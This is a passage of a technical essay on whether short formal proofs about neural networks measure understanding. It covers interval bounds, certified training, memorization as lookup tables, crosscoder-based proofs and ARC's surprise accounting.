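Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by bounding each neuron above and below with linear expressions in the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. The verifier combines these expressions before it computes a range. In the example, both neurons are always on, so the expressions are exact. Subtracting x₁ + x₂ from x₁ + 2x₂ leaves x₂, and the verifier gets the true range.

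Neurons that may be either on or off still make the bound looser. Suppose a neuron's total input, z, lies between −1 and 3. The graph of ReLU bends at zero, so no straight line can match it over this range. The tightest straight line above it is ¾(z + 1), which allows an output of 0.75 at z = 0, where the neuron's actual output is 0.

If the relaxed bound is too weak, the verifier splits the problem, either by cutting the region into smaller parts or by considering an uncertain neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). The neuron is exactly linear in each case. The verifier then computes new bounds for every part and splits again where it has to. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, can work on tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). But twenty uncertain neurons already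 have about a million combinations of on and off. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially, which verifiers try to keep small by tightening their bounds after each split.

Splitting therefore makes the bounds tighter but the proofs longer. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, quote results with and without splitting for a published method of training networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. A verifier could prove that the network was right and locally robust on 51.35% of the test photographs without splitting, and on 63.24% with it. Kaulen and colleagues took 1,311 hours to verify a set of networks trained by this method, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the time to 208 hours and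 left the set of best networks unchanged.

Some verifiers also write out a certificate that a separate program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this ability to the Marabou verifier and tested it on the collision-avoidance networks. Marabou concluded in 113 cases that no input could violate the property. The checker found errors in some of the certificates for these cases, although the conclusions were correct.

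A Marabou certificate is a tree that follows the verifier's search. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that its size depends heavily on the number of splits, and that it may take a lot of memory to store even for a small network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced the size of these certificates about tenfold on several benchmarks. The length of an automatically produced proof is therefore hard to interpret, because most of each original certificate was unnecessary and removing it required no new understanding of the network.

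### Two forward passes instead of 10²¹⁴⁷

The photographs in those experiments come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 10,000 test images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number can change by up to two steps in either direction, it has up to five possible values, so one photograph has up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, permitted versions.

Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs for which a network is proved to be right on every permitted version. Brute force would need up to 10²¹⁴⁷ forward passes for each photograph, while interval bound propagation needs about two. When the second method succeeds, it beats the no-understanding baseline by a far larger factor than any of the proofs about finding the largest of four numbers, without anyone interpreting the network. The verifier groups inputs together, as the argument for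 short proofs requires, but it groups them by how close their pixel values are, which anyone can do without looking at the network.

This is only limited evidence against the hypothesis. Certified accuracy covers the boxes around 10,000 chosen photographs and guarantees nothing about a new photograph. Covering every possible image with boxes of the same size would take about 52 boxes along each of 3,072 dimensions, or roughly 10⁵²⁷² boxes. Someone would also have to decide the right answer for each box, though nearly all of them would contain only coloured noise. Full coverage is realistic only for networks with few inputs, such as those used in collision avoidance.

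Interval bounds have no advantage for measuring plain accuracy on the 10,000 photographs, because running the network once on each photograph gives the exact answer with half the work. They save a huge amount of work only because the score is defined over box-shaped regions, the shape they handle best.

### Training a network to fit the proof

On most networks, interval bounds are too loose to prove anything useful. Certified training addresses this by changing the network. Gowal and colleagues added a second term to the training loss. For each training image, they used the interval bounds to construct the worst scores the bounds allow, with the right answer at its lowest and every other answer at its highest. The added term penalised the network if these scores gave the wrong answer. They began with boxes of radius zero and enlarged them gradually, because training was unstable otherwise.

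They trained a small network on 13 points in a plane. At first, the box was much larger than the set of outputs the network could produce, but it tightened as training continued. They then trained larger networks in the same way and compared interval bounds with those of a far slower solver, which had up to ten minutes for each image. For handwritten digits whose pixels could each change by up to 0.3 of the full scale, interval bounds proved an error rate of at most 8.21%, and the solver proved 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96%. The gap was wider at 2/255, where they were 55.88% and 49.98%. For networks trained in the ordinary way, even the solver found no useful bound in the time allowed.

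Interval bounds are used for training even though they are the loosest and tighter ones exist. De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that loose bounds change more smoothly as the weights change, which makes them easier to optimise. This advantage does not mean that intervals describe the network's workings any better than other bounds do.

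Newer methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training, in which an attack program searches for harmful changes to each image and the network learns from them. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a "teacher" network on such attacks alone. They then train a "student" with the same architecture to imitate the teacher's answers while keeping its own interval bounds tight. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 and for TinyImageNet, which has more categories.

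| Images and limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
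| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The zeros come from only ten images per teacher, and the verifier settled none of them within 1,000 seconds. De Palma ran a similar comparison on 500 images. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher's certified accuracy was 1.2% and the student's was 64.4%. The gap was much smaller on TinyImageNet, with 17.4% for the teacher and 32.6% for the student.

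Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet by tuning existing methods more thoroughly. But they chose training settings on the test images, as is customary in the field, and show that this exaggerates the results. Progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has been slow for years. Well-tuned networks trained with the original interval method reach 35.35%, half a percentage point below the newest student network.

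The teacher and the student at 2/255 show a problem with measuring understanding by proof length. They have the same architecture and hold up about equally well against attacks, though an attack program can miss harmful changes, so the teacher's true robustness may be lower than 72%. Nobody understands one network better than the other, but the student has proofs for about two thirds of the images and the teacher for almost none, because training made the student easier to prove robust.

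Designers can also build the proof into the architecture, as they can with symmetry. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no score can change by more than the largest change to any input number, whatever the weights are. If the right answer's score leads by more than twice the permitted change, no permitted version of the image can change the answer, and one forward pass is enough to prove this. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet, a network of this type, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, with 40.39%. Its proofs are half as long as interval proofs, but they reveal even less about what the network learned, because the only fact they use about the trained network is the size of the right answer's lead.

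### What interval bounds cannot prove

Certified training may reduce accuracy partly because interval bounds rule out some good networks. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives an example with one input and three neighbouring regions: −3 to −1, −1 to 1, and 1 to 3. The small network in the example is robust, but interval propagation gives the same output range, −1 to 1, for all three regions, so the bounds can't be used to distinguish them.

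Mirman and colleagues prove that, for a dataset of three points on a line, intervals can't be used to verify that a ReLU network of any shape is robust right up to the borders between the points' regions, even though a network with a single hidden layer can be that robust. However, earlier results they cite show that networks with tight interval bounds can approximate a wide range of functions. The impossibility result therefore applies where regions with different labels meet, and it's unclear how much of the accuracy lost on photographs it explains.

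Better relaxations have limits too. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that even the most precise method that relaxes one neuron at a time can't give exact bounds for a class of simple functions of several inputs, whatever network computes them. Taking the larger of two numbers is one such function. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that even when a method relaxes several neurons and layers together, for any factor there is a network whose proved range exceeds its true range by at least that factor. So a verifier that uses one of these methods without splitting can fail on a network that someone understands completely, as an interval verifier would for B − A in the toy example.

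### Does the training make the mechanism simpler?

One could reply that certified training doesn't cheat the measure, because a network with a tight interval bound really is simpler. This is partly right. In the toy example, the bound was exact when the neurons' contributions added up and loose when they cancelled. A tight bound for a trained network therefore suggests that the network's answer within the region doesn't depend on large contributions cancelling. The record of the run also lists the range of every neuron. If no neuron can switch between on and off, the network acts throughout the region as a single linear formula, which a reader could write down.

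But this explains little. A formula for one photograph has 3,072 coefficients for each category, another photograph may need a different formula, and neither formula shows which features the network uses to recognize a cat. Networks that avoid cancellation could also use many different methods to tell cats from dogs.

Gowal and colleagues also note that in several earlier studies, a network trained with one verification method in mind was easy to verify only by that method. If training had made the mechanism simpler in general, the network should have been easier to verify by other methods too. This suggests that a short proof can reflect a match between one network and one verifier.

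Gross has proposed altering networks for a different purpose, to suppress the noise that makes proofs fail. He told Filan that he was advising projects on whether fine-tuning, a short further round of training, could do this. For example, if the leftovers that ruined the shortest max-of-four proofs were zero, the verifier would not need to bound them.

Some noise comes from parts of a network that do useful work on other inputs, so fine-tuning can't simply remove it. Networks seem to store many features as directions in a high-dimensional space, where random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular and so interfere very little. Proving that they are close to perpendicular takes a lot of computation, because a verifier has to compare every pair, and 10,000 directions make about 50 million pairs. Gross thinks any faster check of random directions would require solving open problems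 in computer science. He suggests choosing the directions systematically instead, so that a general argument can bound all the overlaps at once. More broadly, he would like to "shuffle the network around" until things that work on average work systematically.

This seems a better route to understanding than certified training, provided that the changes don't alter the network's behaviour. If fine-tuning removes something and the answers stay the same, we learn that it didn't matter in the original network either. Certified training does alter behaviour, since the students in the table lost between 7 and 20 percentage points of ordinary accuracy compared with their teachers. They must work differently from their teachers, so a proof about a student explains nothing about the teacher.

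Even when fine-tuning succeeds, the proof applies to the altered network, so people have to use that one. Rounding the inputs has the same drawback. Fine-tuning that directly rewards a tighter bound is also risky, because it becomes a form of certified training and may make the network easier to verify without making it any easier to understand. Rewarding smaller leftovers is safer, because a person first has to work out which part of the network is the mechanism and which part is left over.

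There is little direct evidence on whether certified networks are easier to interpret. De Palma and colleagues studied a certified network that recognizes handwritten digits and has about 230,000 ReLU neurons. For one image, they computed a verified explanation of the network's answer, meaning a set of pixels that, if held fixed, guarantees the answer even when the other pixels change within a limit. The set covered so much of the image that they judged it too large to be meaningful. Many pixels were included only because the verifier ran out of time before it could rule them out.

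They then separated these undecided pixels from those where the verifier had found a change that altered the answer. The second group was small and suggested a recognisable way of turning the digit into another. That is a useful result for a network of this size, but it shows which pixels matter for one image, not how the network uses them. Without the same analysis of an ordinary network, it also can't show that certified training helped. The teachers and students would make a good comparison, since both networks in each pair have the same architecture and have learned the same task.

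## Stored answers: lookup tables in the proof and in the network

A verifier has to compute interval bounds from the weights, though this requires no knowledge of what the network has learned. A proof can also contain answers worked out beforehand, either in the hint or in the verifier itself. Some networks may be little more than stores of answers, and a long list of cases could correctly explain how they work.

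### A hint that lists the outputs

Wu and colleagues require the bound to be valid for every hint, so a hint that just contains the accuracy can't raise it. A list of the network's outputs on every input doesn't help either, because the verifier has to check each entry, and the only general way to do that is to run the network. Checking the list therefore takes one forward pass per input, the same as brute force.

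Adding every neuron's activity to the list doesn't help. To check a recorded value, the verifier has to multiply the neuron's inputs by its weights and add up the results, which is how the network computes the value.

A table saves work only if its entries are easier to check than to compute. Suppose someone trains a network to find the prime factors of large numbers. The verifier needs the correct factors to score the network, and finding them could take far longer than running the network. If the hint lists the factors, the verifier can check them by multiplying them together and testing that each is prime. This could greatly shorten the proof, but the saving comes from the task and would be just as large for a network with random weights. The verifier would still have to run the network on every number.

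### A verifier that accepts only one network

Soundness for every hint keeps unchecked answers out of the hint, but someone can still write them into the verifier. In an invented example, someone runs one of the networks that find the largest of four numbers on all 16.8 million inputs and finds that its accuracy is 99.92%. They then write a verifier that contains that figure and a copy of the network's weights. Given any network of the same architecture, the verifier compares each weight with the stored copy and returns 99.92% if they all match and 0% otherwise.

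This verifier is sound for all weights. If the network matches the stored one, the verifier returns 99.92%, which is that network's true accuracy, measured in advance, so the bound is exact. Otherwise it returns 0%, which is a valid lower bound for any network.

The run is also very short. The network has 8,320 weights (two 64-by-32 tables, one 4-by-32 table and four 32-by-32 matrices), so the verifier needs 8,320 comparisons, fewer operations than it takes to run the network once. Gross had guessed that no proof of that length could do better than checking a single input. But the record of the run contains only 8,320 confirmations that one number equals another, and nothing about attending to large numbers or copying them.

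The missing work is in the soundness argument, *Q*. For an ordinary verifier, *Q* rests on theorems that hold for any weights. Here it includes the claim that one particular network has an accuracy of 99.92%, which is supported only by the brute-force run on 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues don't count *Q* toward a proof's length because it is normally tiny compared with the weights, but this *Q* contains a copy of the weights and the record of that run.

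| Verifier | Operations in the run | With the soundness argument | Mean bound on 151 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| One-network | 2¹³ | about 2⁴⁷ | 0.7% |

When *Q* is counted, the one-network verifier is slightly longer than the brute-force proof. Supporting the stored figure with the cubic proof instead would save work, but the verifier could then return only the cubic bound, and the total would be slightly longer than the cubic proof. Whichever proof supplies the stored answer, the verifier can never be shorter or give a tighter bound than that proof.

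The last column suggests another remedy, testing a verifier on many separately trained networks. The one-network verifier returns 0% for 150 of the 151 networks. Its author could respond by storing all 151 with their accuracies, which would raise the mean bound to 99.92%. The run would take hardly any longer, because the first few weights are enough to find the only stored network that could match. The test is therefore reliable only for networks trained after the verifier is finalized. Gross and colleagues came close to such a test when they worked out their interpretation on one network and then ran the verifiers on all 151.

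The verifier that Wu and colleagues wrote also compares the real network with another one, the idealized model. But it builds the idealized model from an untrusted hint and establishes that model's accuracy during the run, with one forward pass. One pass is enough only because the idealized model is symmetrical. If the hint were a copy of the real network, the two networks would not differ, but the verifier would have to run the copy on all 14,400 pairs to establish its accuracy.

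### When the labels are random

In the one-network example, the stored answer hides a mechanism that people have already worked out. A network trained on random labels may have much less of a mechanism to hide. Suppose someone labels each of 50,000 photographs by rolling a ten-sided die. A large enough network can learn every label, although no rule connects the labels to what is in the photographs.

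A counting argument shows that the labels almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible ways to label the photographs, or about 2¹⁶⁶⁰⁹⁶, so a list of labels takes about 166,096 bits. Each description picks out at most one labelling, and fewer than 2¹⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 166,000 bits. So fewer than one labelling in 2⁹⁶ has a description that saves even 0.06% of the list. This is true in any language fixed before the die is rolled.

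A person could therefore understand such a network completely and still need the whole list to state what it does. But it might be easy to explain how the network finds an entry. The names and numbers in a telephone book don't compress much either, yet one sentence about alphabetical order explains how to look someone up.

Understanding how the network looks things up could also make the proof much shorter than brute force, because a network that stores more answers needs more weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings and measured how many bits each one stored. Their capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower capacity, 0.78 bits per weight, for another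 family of transformers trained on random labels, but there too capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a network would need about 920,000 weights to store a million random labels from ten categories. If a forward pass uses each weight once, checking all the labels by brute force takes about 920 billion operations, while reading each weight and each label once takes fewer than two million. The work in a brute-force proof grows with the square of the number of stored labels. If a proof could check each label where it is stored, the work would grow only in proportion to that number.

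Someone could build a network for which such a proof looks possible. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a layer that stores facts made of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as France, capital and Paris. The layer has three neurons for each pair of subject and answer. Given the relation and the answer, it gives the right subject a score of 4 and competing entries a score of 1 or less. A verifier could check each fact at the three neurons for its subject and answer, if it also had a general argument that the other neurons add too little to change the result. The proof would be mostly a table, and it would be illuminating because the network is a table and the proof would show where each entry is.

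### How trained networks store facts

Training doesn't seem to produce such a tidy table. Language models seem to store much of their factual knowledge in the MLPs, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention. According to Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, earlier interpretability work assumed that individual neurons hold facts, but a network organised this way would need more weights than language models appear to use. They use a version of the counting argument to prove that if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Language models seem to store facts at about this rate.

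Networks can reach that rate by spreading each fact over many weights. The simplest scheme is the Hebbian memory, in which each fact has a key, such as a vector for "capital of France", and a value, such as a vector for "Paris". Given a query, the memory returns the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the query.

For example, suppose the value for the key (1, 0) is Paris, and the value for the key (0.6, 0.8) is Rome. The query (1, 0) overlaps fully with the first key and by 0.6 with the second, so Paris scores 1, Rome scores 0.6, and the answer is right. Now add a third key, (0.8, −0.6), whose value is also Rome. It overlaps with the query by 0.8, so Rome's score rises to 1.4 and the memory gives the wrong answer. Garcia and colleagues call this interference cross-talk. In a layer that they construct for facts with randomly spread keys and values,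 the right answer's lead is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (md)),

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the length of the vectors and C a constant.

Such a memory is much harder to verify than one with separate neurons for each fact, because whether it answers a query correctly depends on how that query's key overlaps with all the others. Garcia and colleagues extend their formula to keys and values in any arrangement, but the extended formula includes measures of crowding that a verifier would have to compute from every pair of keys. Gross described the same difficulty with nearly perpendicular directions.

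Garcia and colleagues also prove that the output of any MLP is exactly a sum of its outputs on the stored examples, weighted by a measure of each example's similarity to the query. This is an algebraic identity that holds for random weights as well as trained ones, subject to a technical condition, because the similarity measure incorporates everything the layer does to its inputs. Being able to describe a layer as a lookup table is therefore no evidence that training made it one.

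Their editing experiment is better evidence. They replaced the MLP in a small transformer with one that stored a changed set of facts. The transformer gave the new answers, and its answers about the other facts hardly changed. When they used earlier editing methods to change a tenth of the facts, the scores fell as low as about 30%. In this artificial task, at least, the MLP works as a separate, replaceable store of facts.

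Weights can store the same facts in different ways. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied a memory made of a single matrix with d² weights. They derived that it can store p random associations as long as p log p is less than d²/2. For d = 1,000 this gives about 46,500 associations in a million weights, though the limited-size memories they trained stored somewhat more than the formula predicts. The best matrix stores far more than the Hebbian sum, in which the scores of the right answers vary widely. The best matrix raises each of these scores just above the highest score that a wrong answer is likely to reach.

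A list of correct answers would not show which of these two methods a memory uses. The more efficient method is also harder to prove things about, because its right answers score only slightly higher than the wrong ones. A worst-case bound on the interference must be very tight to prove anything about a memory that is nearly full.

### Beyond a table

Some recent experiments test whether networks do more than store separate entries. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting points on the same photographs with the same random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training photographs. On new photographs they became more and more confident but disagreed with one another, while networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed. So although the networks trained on random labels store the same table, they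 don't share a fixed rule for photographs outside it, such as "use the label of the most similar training photograph".

Attri and Guth also found that a network had to be shown each image fewer times when there were more images to memorize, even if the labels were random or the images were only noise. They conclude that networks don't memorize the examples entirely independently. To reach 95% accuracy on *n* photographs with random labels, a network had to be shown each one about 34.7 + *b*/*n* times, where *b* is roughly 75,000, or about 34.7*n* + 75,000 presentations in total. But the total would have the same form if every photograph took the same number of presentations to memorize and training took a fixed number to get started, so the formula is weak evidence against a lookup table. The value of *b* was about the same for true labels, random labels and noise, which fits this explanation.

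Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence of structure in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained models to memorize a graph made of many separate paths of equal length leading out from one central point. The models learned every link, and for three quarters of the paths they also learned which first step leads to the end point. They then had to name the first step for the remaining end points. A model that only looked up links would have to trace the path back one link at a time, for up to ten links, and the training included no examples of this. Yet some models got every answer right on graphs with as many as 50,000 points.

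The models could do this because they had placed the points of each path close together in their internal vector space. To find the first step, a model only needs to pick the candidate nearest to the end point. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory. It developed even in models trained only on single links, not on questions about paths.

Nobody fully understands why this happens. The models have the capacity to store a plain table, since the same architectures can learn one if the researchers freeze the vectors. In small examples, wide models learned a table within two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred. Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that, for graphs like these, a table takes only one to two times as many bits as the geometry.

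A proof that checked every link separately would look the same whether a model used a table or a geometry, and the two descriptions are too similar in length to show which is right. The difference matters only for questions that go beyond the stored links. For unrelated facts, Noroozizadeh and colleagues think a table still describes the model well enough. They also suspect that transformers use a mix of both.

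### A proof that carries the dataset

A crosscoder offers a way to combine a table with an explanation, because one short list of active features describes all of a model's layers at once. In 2025, a few weeks into a project on the idea, Gross outlined to Filan how a crosscoder could yield a proof almost automatically:

1. Run the model on every data point, record its activity and train the crosscoder on the records. This is very expensive, but it counts as part of the search.
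2. Encode each data point as a list of features and their strengths. The proof carries the whole encoded dataset as a hint.
3. Decode each list at the last layer and work out the model's loss from there. If the crosscoder were perfect, this would be the true loss.
4. Decode each list at the first layer and measure how far the result is from the real input.
5. Bound how much the errors could change the output by the time they reach the last layer.

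Following the errors through the model separately for each data point would save no compute compared with brute force. Gross therefore proposed running each feature through the model on its own and adding up the results. This is valid only if the features hardly affect one another, so the verifier also has to bound the interactions between pairs of features. He estimated the compute required at roughly that of one forward pass multiplied by the square of the number of features.

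The encoded dataset is a table whose entries are easier to check than to compute. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* gives the full proof, in which the verifier only checks that the listed features add up to nearly the right activity and never runs the crosscoder's encoder. In the main experiment, about 20 features are active at a time and each layer's activity consists of 768 numbers, so rebuilding one layer's activity takes about 15,000 multiplications. Multiplying by one 768-by-768 matrix takes about 590,000, and the model has several such matrices in each layer.

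The encoding can also contain the answer, because the encoder reads the last layer as well as the first. For example, a feature for "the next word is Paris" could decode to nothing in the early layers and to a strong signal in the last. The proof accounts for this by comparing, at each layer, what the layer does to a feature in isolation with what the crosscoder predicts for the next layer. If a feature appears from nothing, its whole signal counts as error, so storing the answer this way only weakens the bound.

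Genuine computation weakens the bound in the same way. To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to combine a feature for France with a feature for capitals, since neither produces Paris alone. The proof treats the result of this combination as an error. A crosscoder shows which features are present but not how some of them produce others, which is a large part of the mechanism.

### Interactions between features

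Gross expected the complete bounds to be vacuous unless the number of features was "pretty close to the number of data points". The later results are consistent with this, as the bounds for whole models are still vacuous. The paper covers the MLP layers in detail and attention only in part, and it defers the layers that rescale the activity.

For each neuron in an MLP, the proof keeps the largest feature contribution and counts the rest as error. Suppose a neuron receives 5 from one feature, 1 from another and −1 from a third. The total is 5, the same as the largest contribution, but the bound allows for an error of 2 because it ignores the cancellation between the other two. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature supplied only 30% of the contributions to a neuron on average, so most of the activity counted as error.

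The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the smaller contributions. The largest feature's share rose to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the reconstructed activity, and to 92% with a 25% larger error. When they kept only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer, an ordinary crosscoder preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, and one trained with a moderate penalty preserved 63%. A language model's descriptions of the features were about as accurate as before. However, a stronger penalty halved the performance that the full reconstruction recovered in that layer.

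This resembles certified training, but the penalty changes only the crosscoder, so any resulting proof would still be about the original model. If the penalty made the description worse, that would show up as a larger error.

### Where a dictionary stops being a table

At one extreme, a crosscoder could have a separate feature for every data point. Its dictionary of features would be the dataset, and checking all the pairs would take far more work than brute force. At the other extreme, different combinations of a few features would account for every data point. The main crosscoder has 1,536 features, which can be combined 20 at a time in about 10⁴⁵ ways.

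Even so, its 1,536 features make about 2.4 million ordered pairs, while the training set has 2.1 million stories. By Gross's rough formula, the proof would take about as many forward passes as running the model once on every story. (This comparison makes the crosscoder look slightly worse than it is, since one pass over a story covers many words.) Larger datasets allow more features before the proof takes as many passes as running the model on the data. Morris and colleagues mention a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and it would take nearly four million features for the number of pairs to exceed that.

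Adding new data is a practical way to tell a dictionary from a table. A table needs a new entry for every new case, whereas a dictionary should describe new stories with its existing features and with errors no larger than before. The encoded dataset still gets longer, so a crosscoder proof always contains a table as well, but a reader can learn only from the features and the way each layer transforms them.

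Merging similar inputs also shortens the table, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes clustering input tokens as a promising route to useful bounds. A verifier would run the model on one member of each cluster and bound how much the output could differ for the others. Merging exact copies takes no insight. If a dataset contains every text ten times, merging the copies makes the proof one tenth as long for any model, so a fair brute-force baseline counts only distinct texts.

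The bound still holds for near-copies only if the model treats them nearly alike. If two words have the same meaning but very different internal vectors, the verifier must find something in the weights that justifies treating them as one case.

In the group-multiplication networks, such a reason reduces the cases to check for a single neuron, but not for the whole network. In the simple family of neurons, each neuron's response to the first permutation depends only on which object that permutation sends to a given place. For one neuron, a verifier could therefore check one permutation from each of five groups of 24, instead of all 120. The 14,400 pairs of inputs reduce to 25 cases for that neuron. But another neuron responds to a different place, so it sorts the permutations into different groups. Together, the neurons in a complete family distinguish all 120 permutations, so a verifier can't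 merge any of them for the network as a whole.

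## A circuit that is always true: counting an explanation in bits

Whether a list of stored answers is an acceptable explanation depends on how you weigh its length against how much it explains. This is hard to judge for proofs, because their length is a number of operations and their tightness is a ratio, so the two can't be compared directly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group that had supported the work of Gross and colleagues, proposed measuring both in bits and adding them up (*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, 2024).

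In information theory, an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit, and ten heads in a row carry ten. Surprise accounting gives an explanation the score

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once you have it.

The first term counts how often something in the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason, and corresponds to the length of a proof. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given the explanation, and corresponds to the looseness of a bound. A lower total means a better explanation.

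### From 256 bits to 23

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, that feed both an upper and a lower half. In each half, four gates each take a pair of inputs, two gates take the results of those four, and a seventh takes the results of those two. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate if at least one is. Some wires also have a NOT, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

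With no explanation, each output could just as easily have been FALSE, so the 256 outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. The brute-force proof also has 256 cases.

The final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE output now carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

The next step is to compare each wire in the upper half with its counterpart in the lower half. In each of the eight pairs in the first layer, exactly one wire has a NOT. In the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Noticing this takes 15 bits. Matching gates in the first layer therefore receive opposite inputs. If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are always opposite. If both are the same type, their outputs agree half the time. Someone who hasn't looked at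 the gate types would therefore expect the outputs to agree a quarter of the time, which is a correlation of −0.5. The correlation halves at each subsequent layer and is −0.125 at the final gate, which raises the chance of a TRUE output from 75% to 78.125%.

The last pattern is that each AND gate in the upper half corresponds to an OR gate in the lower half, and vice versa. This adds seven bits to the count. By De Morgan's laws, "a and b" is false exactly when "not a, or not b" is true, so each lower gate always outputs the opposite of its counterpart. The final gate therefore computes "X or not X" for some statement X, which is always true.

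| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC can be confident that no better explanation exists because it built the circuit. It chose the upper half at random, copied it in negated form to make the lower half, and joined the halves with an OR. The copying fixed 21 choices in the lower half (seven gate types and fourteen possible NOTs), and the joining fixed two more. Building the circuit therefore took 23 bits of selection, the same number of bits as the explanation uses. ARC's general rule is that when these two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

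The third row of the table suggests a difficulty for automated searches. ARC hopes to find explanations of neural networks by adjusting their free parameters to minimise total surprise. The pattern of NOTs takes 15 bits to describe and saves 15.08, but only because there are 256 outputs to explain. With half as many outputs, adding the pattern would have raised the total surprise, and a search that accepted only improvements would have stopped at the OR gate, two steps short of the full explanation.

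### What the 23 bits leave out

The 23-bit explanation is also a proof. A verifier can confirm it with 23 checks on the wires and gates, while brute force evaluates 15 gates on each of 256 inputs, or 3,840 gate evaluations. The proof is short and perfectly tight, and it explains why the output is always TRUE.

The reader doesn't know what X is, though. The explanation would be the same for any of the 2²¹ (about two million) combinations of gates and NOTs that could make up the upper half. X is true for one input out of 256 if the upper half has only AND gates and no NOTs, and for 255 if it has only OR gates.

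One can argue that the explanation is missing nothing. If someone replaced the upper half and changed the lower half to match, the output would still always be TRUE, so the details of X are not part of the reason. The score supports this view, because describing the upper half would add 21 bits and remove no surprise, raising the total from 23 to 44. The explanation is also more complete than the one based on symmetry for the group-multiplication networks, which did not establish whether the accuracy was 100% or 0%.

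But people usually want to know how a system works so they can predict what it will do when something changes. Suppose a fault makes the lower half always output FALSE. The circuit then outputs X, and we can't tell from the 23 bits whether X is almost always TRUE or almost never TRUE. In a neural network, a computation that cancels out in one output might also affect another. A proof about the first output could then leave out the part of the network that most needs examining.

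The omission is harmless for explaining why the output is always TRUE, but it matters if the score is supposed to measure how well someone understands the circuit. Surprise accounting scores an explanation of one chosen behaviour. If that behaviour also included the value of X on every input, there would be about 256 more bits to explain, and a 21-bit description of the upper half would remove far more surprise than it added. Similarly, a short, tight proof of a network's performance can show a complete understanding of why the network scores well and still leave most of its mechanism unknown.

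### Estimates in place of worst cases

Although the best explanation of the circuit is a proof, ARC thinks that provable guarantees are unworkable for large neural networks. A proof must assume the worst about every interaction between the parts. In the shortest max-of-four proofs, this made the bound vacuous even though the leftovers were negligible. A better bound would need a proof that the leftovers contain no harmful pattern, and it is generally hard to prove that something lacks structure. The digits of π, one of ARC's examples, seem to be evenly spread, but when ARC wrote, mathematicians regarded a proof of this as out of reach.

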